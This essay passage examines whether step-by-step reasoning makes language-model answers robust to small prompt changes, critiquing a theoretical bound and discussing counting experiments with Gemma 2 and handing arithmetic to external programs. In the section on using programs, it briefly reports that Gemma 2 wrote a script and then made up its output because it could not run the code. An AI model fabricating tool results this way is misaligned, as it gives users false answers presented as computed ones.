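### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

The usual remedy is to let the model write out its working, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Wang and colleagues try to prove that this makes answers more stable. They describe reasoning as a repeated update $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$, where $x$ is a vector for the prompt and $h_k$ the model's internal state after step $k$. A difference in the state grows by a factor of at most $\gamma$ per step, and a change $\delta$ in the prompt adds at most $C\|\delta\|$. After $K$ steps, the difference $\varepsilon_K$ between the two states satisfies

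$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C\,(1-\gamma^K)}{1-\gamma}\right)\|\delta\|$$

where $A$ is the largest value of $\|\varepsilon_1\|/\|\delta\|$. They assume that $\gamma$ is below 1, so that each step shrinks the difference it inherits, and conclude that more steps lower the bound, though never to zero.

The formula implies that the bound grows with the number of steps. Both versions start from the same state, so the first step can produce a difference of at most $C\|\delta\|$, and $A$ is at most $C$. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor multiplying $\|\delta\|$ is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and close to 2 for many. It rises because every step reads the altered prompt again. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the factor grows without limit, and with $\gamma = 1.1$ it is about 1,280 after 50 steps.

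In the experiments, answers varied less as the number of reasoning steps rose, until the variation levelled off. The theory doesn't explain this pattern. The results are averaged over all models and datasets, so much of the trend could come from models that write longer reasoning and are more accurate anyway.

The update formula also leaves out the most useful feature of written steps, which is that the model passes on tokens. If rounding shifts the logits by 0.1 and the margin is 5, the model still chooses the same token, so the next step receives the same text. Traces of the error remain in the stored keys and values of earlier positions. Digital electronics stays reliable in a similar way, by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1 before passing it on.

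If even a small error changes a token, the wrong token becomes part of the text, and later steps build on it. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%. Writing out more steps therefore helps only if it makes each step much more reliable, or if the model finds and corrects its mistakes.

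When Yehudai and colleagues let the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model count step by step, its error still grew with the length of the list. In a list of 20 numbers with six 2s, it went through the entries one at a time but wrote a line for a 2 that wasn't there and counted seven. Deciding whether an entry is a 2 requires no unusual sensitivity, but the model had lost its place in the list.

Written steps don't remove the need for high sensitivity, because the contexts for two problems that differ in one digit still differ only in that digit when the working first diverges. The steps help because copying a digit or adding two digits is much easier to learn than a whole multiplication, even if both require the same Lipschitz constant.

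### Leaving the calculation to a program

Yehudai and colleagues recommend handing counting tasks to external code. A program can count or multiply whole numbers of any practical size without error, so the limits on width, precision and attention no longer apply to the calculation. This only works if the model can run the code. On longer lists, Gemma 2 often wrote a Python script and then made up the output because it could not run the script.

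When a model uses a program for arithmetic, reliability depends heavily on how the program receives the numbers. If the model types them in, it must copy each digit correctly, so changing a digit in the prompt must still change the model's output by a clear margin. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per digit, the model would copy all the digits of a 50-digit calculation correctly 99.5% of the time. That is far better than most models manage on long multiplications without a program, but the two-point bound still applies to the copying.

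The program can instead read the numbers directly from the user's file or message. The model then only has to write an instruction such as "count the 7s in this list", which is the same whatever the list contains. If the program also displays the result, the model doesn't have to copy it, so none of the model's output needs to depend on the digits. A certificate that changing a digit can't alter the model's output is then compatible with a correct answer every time.
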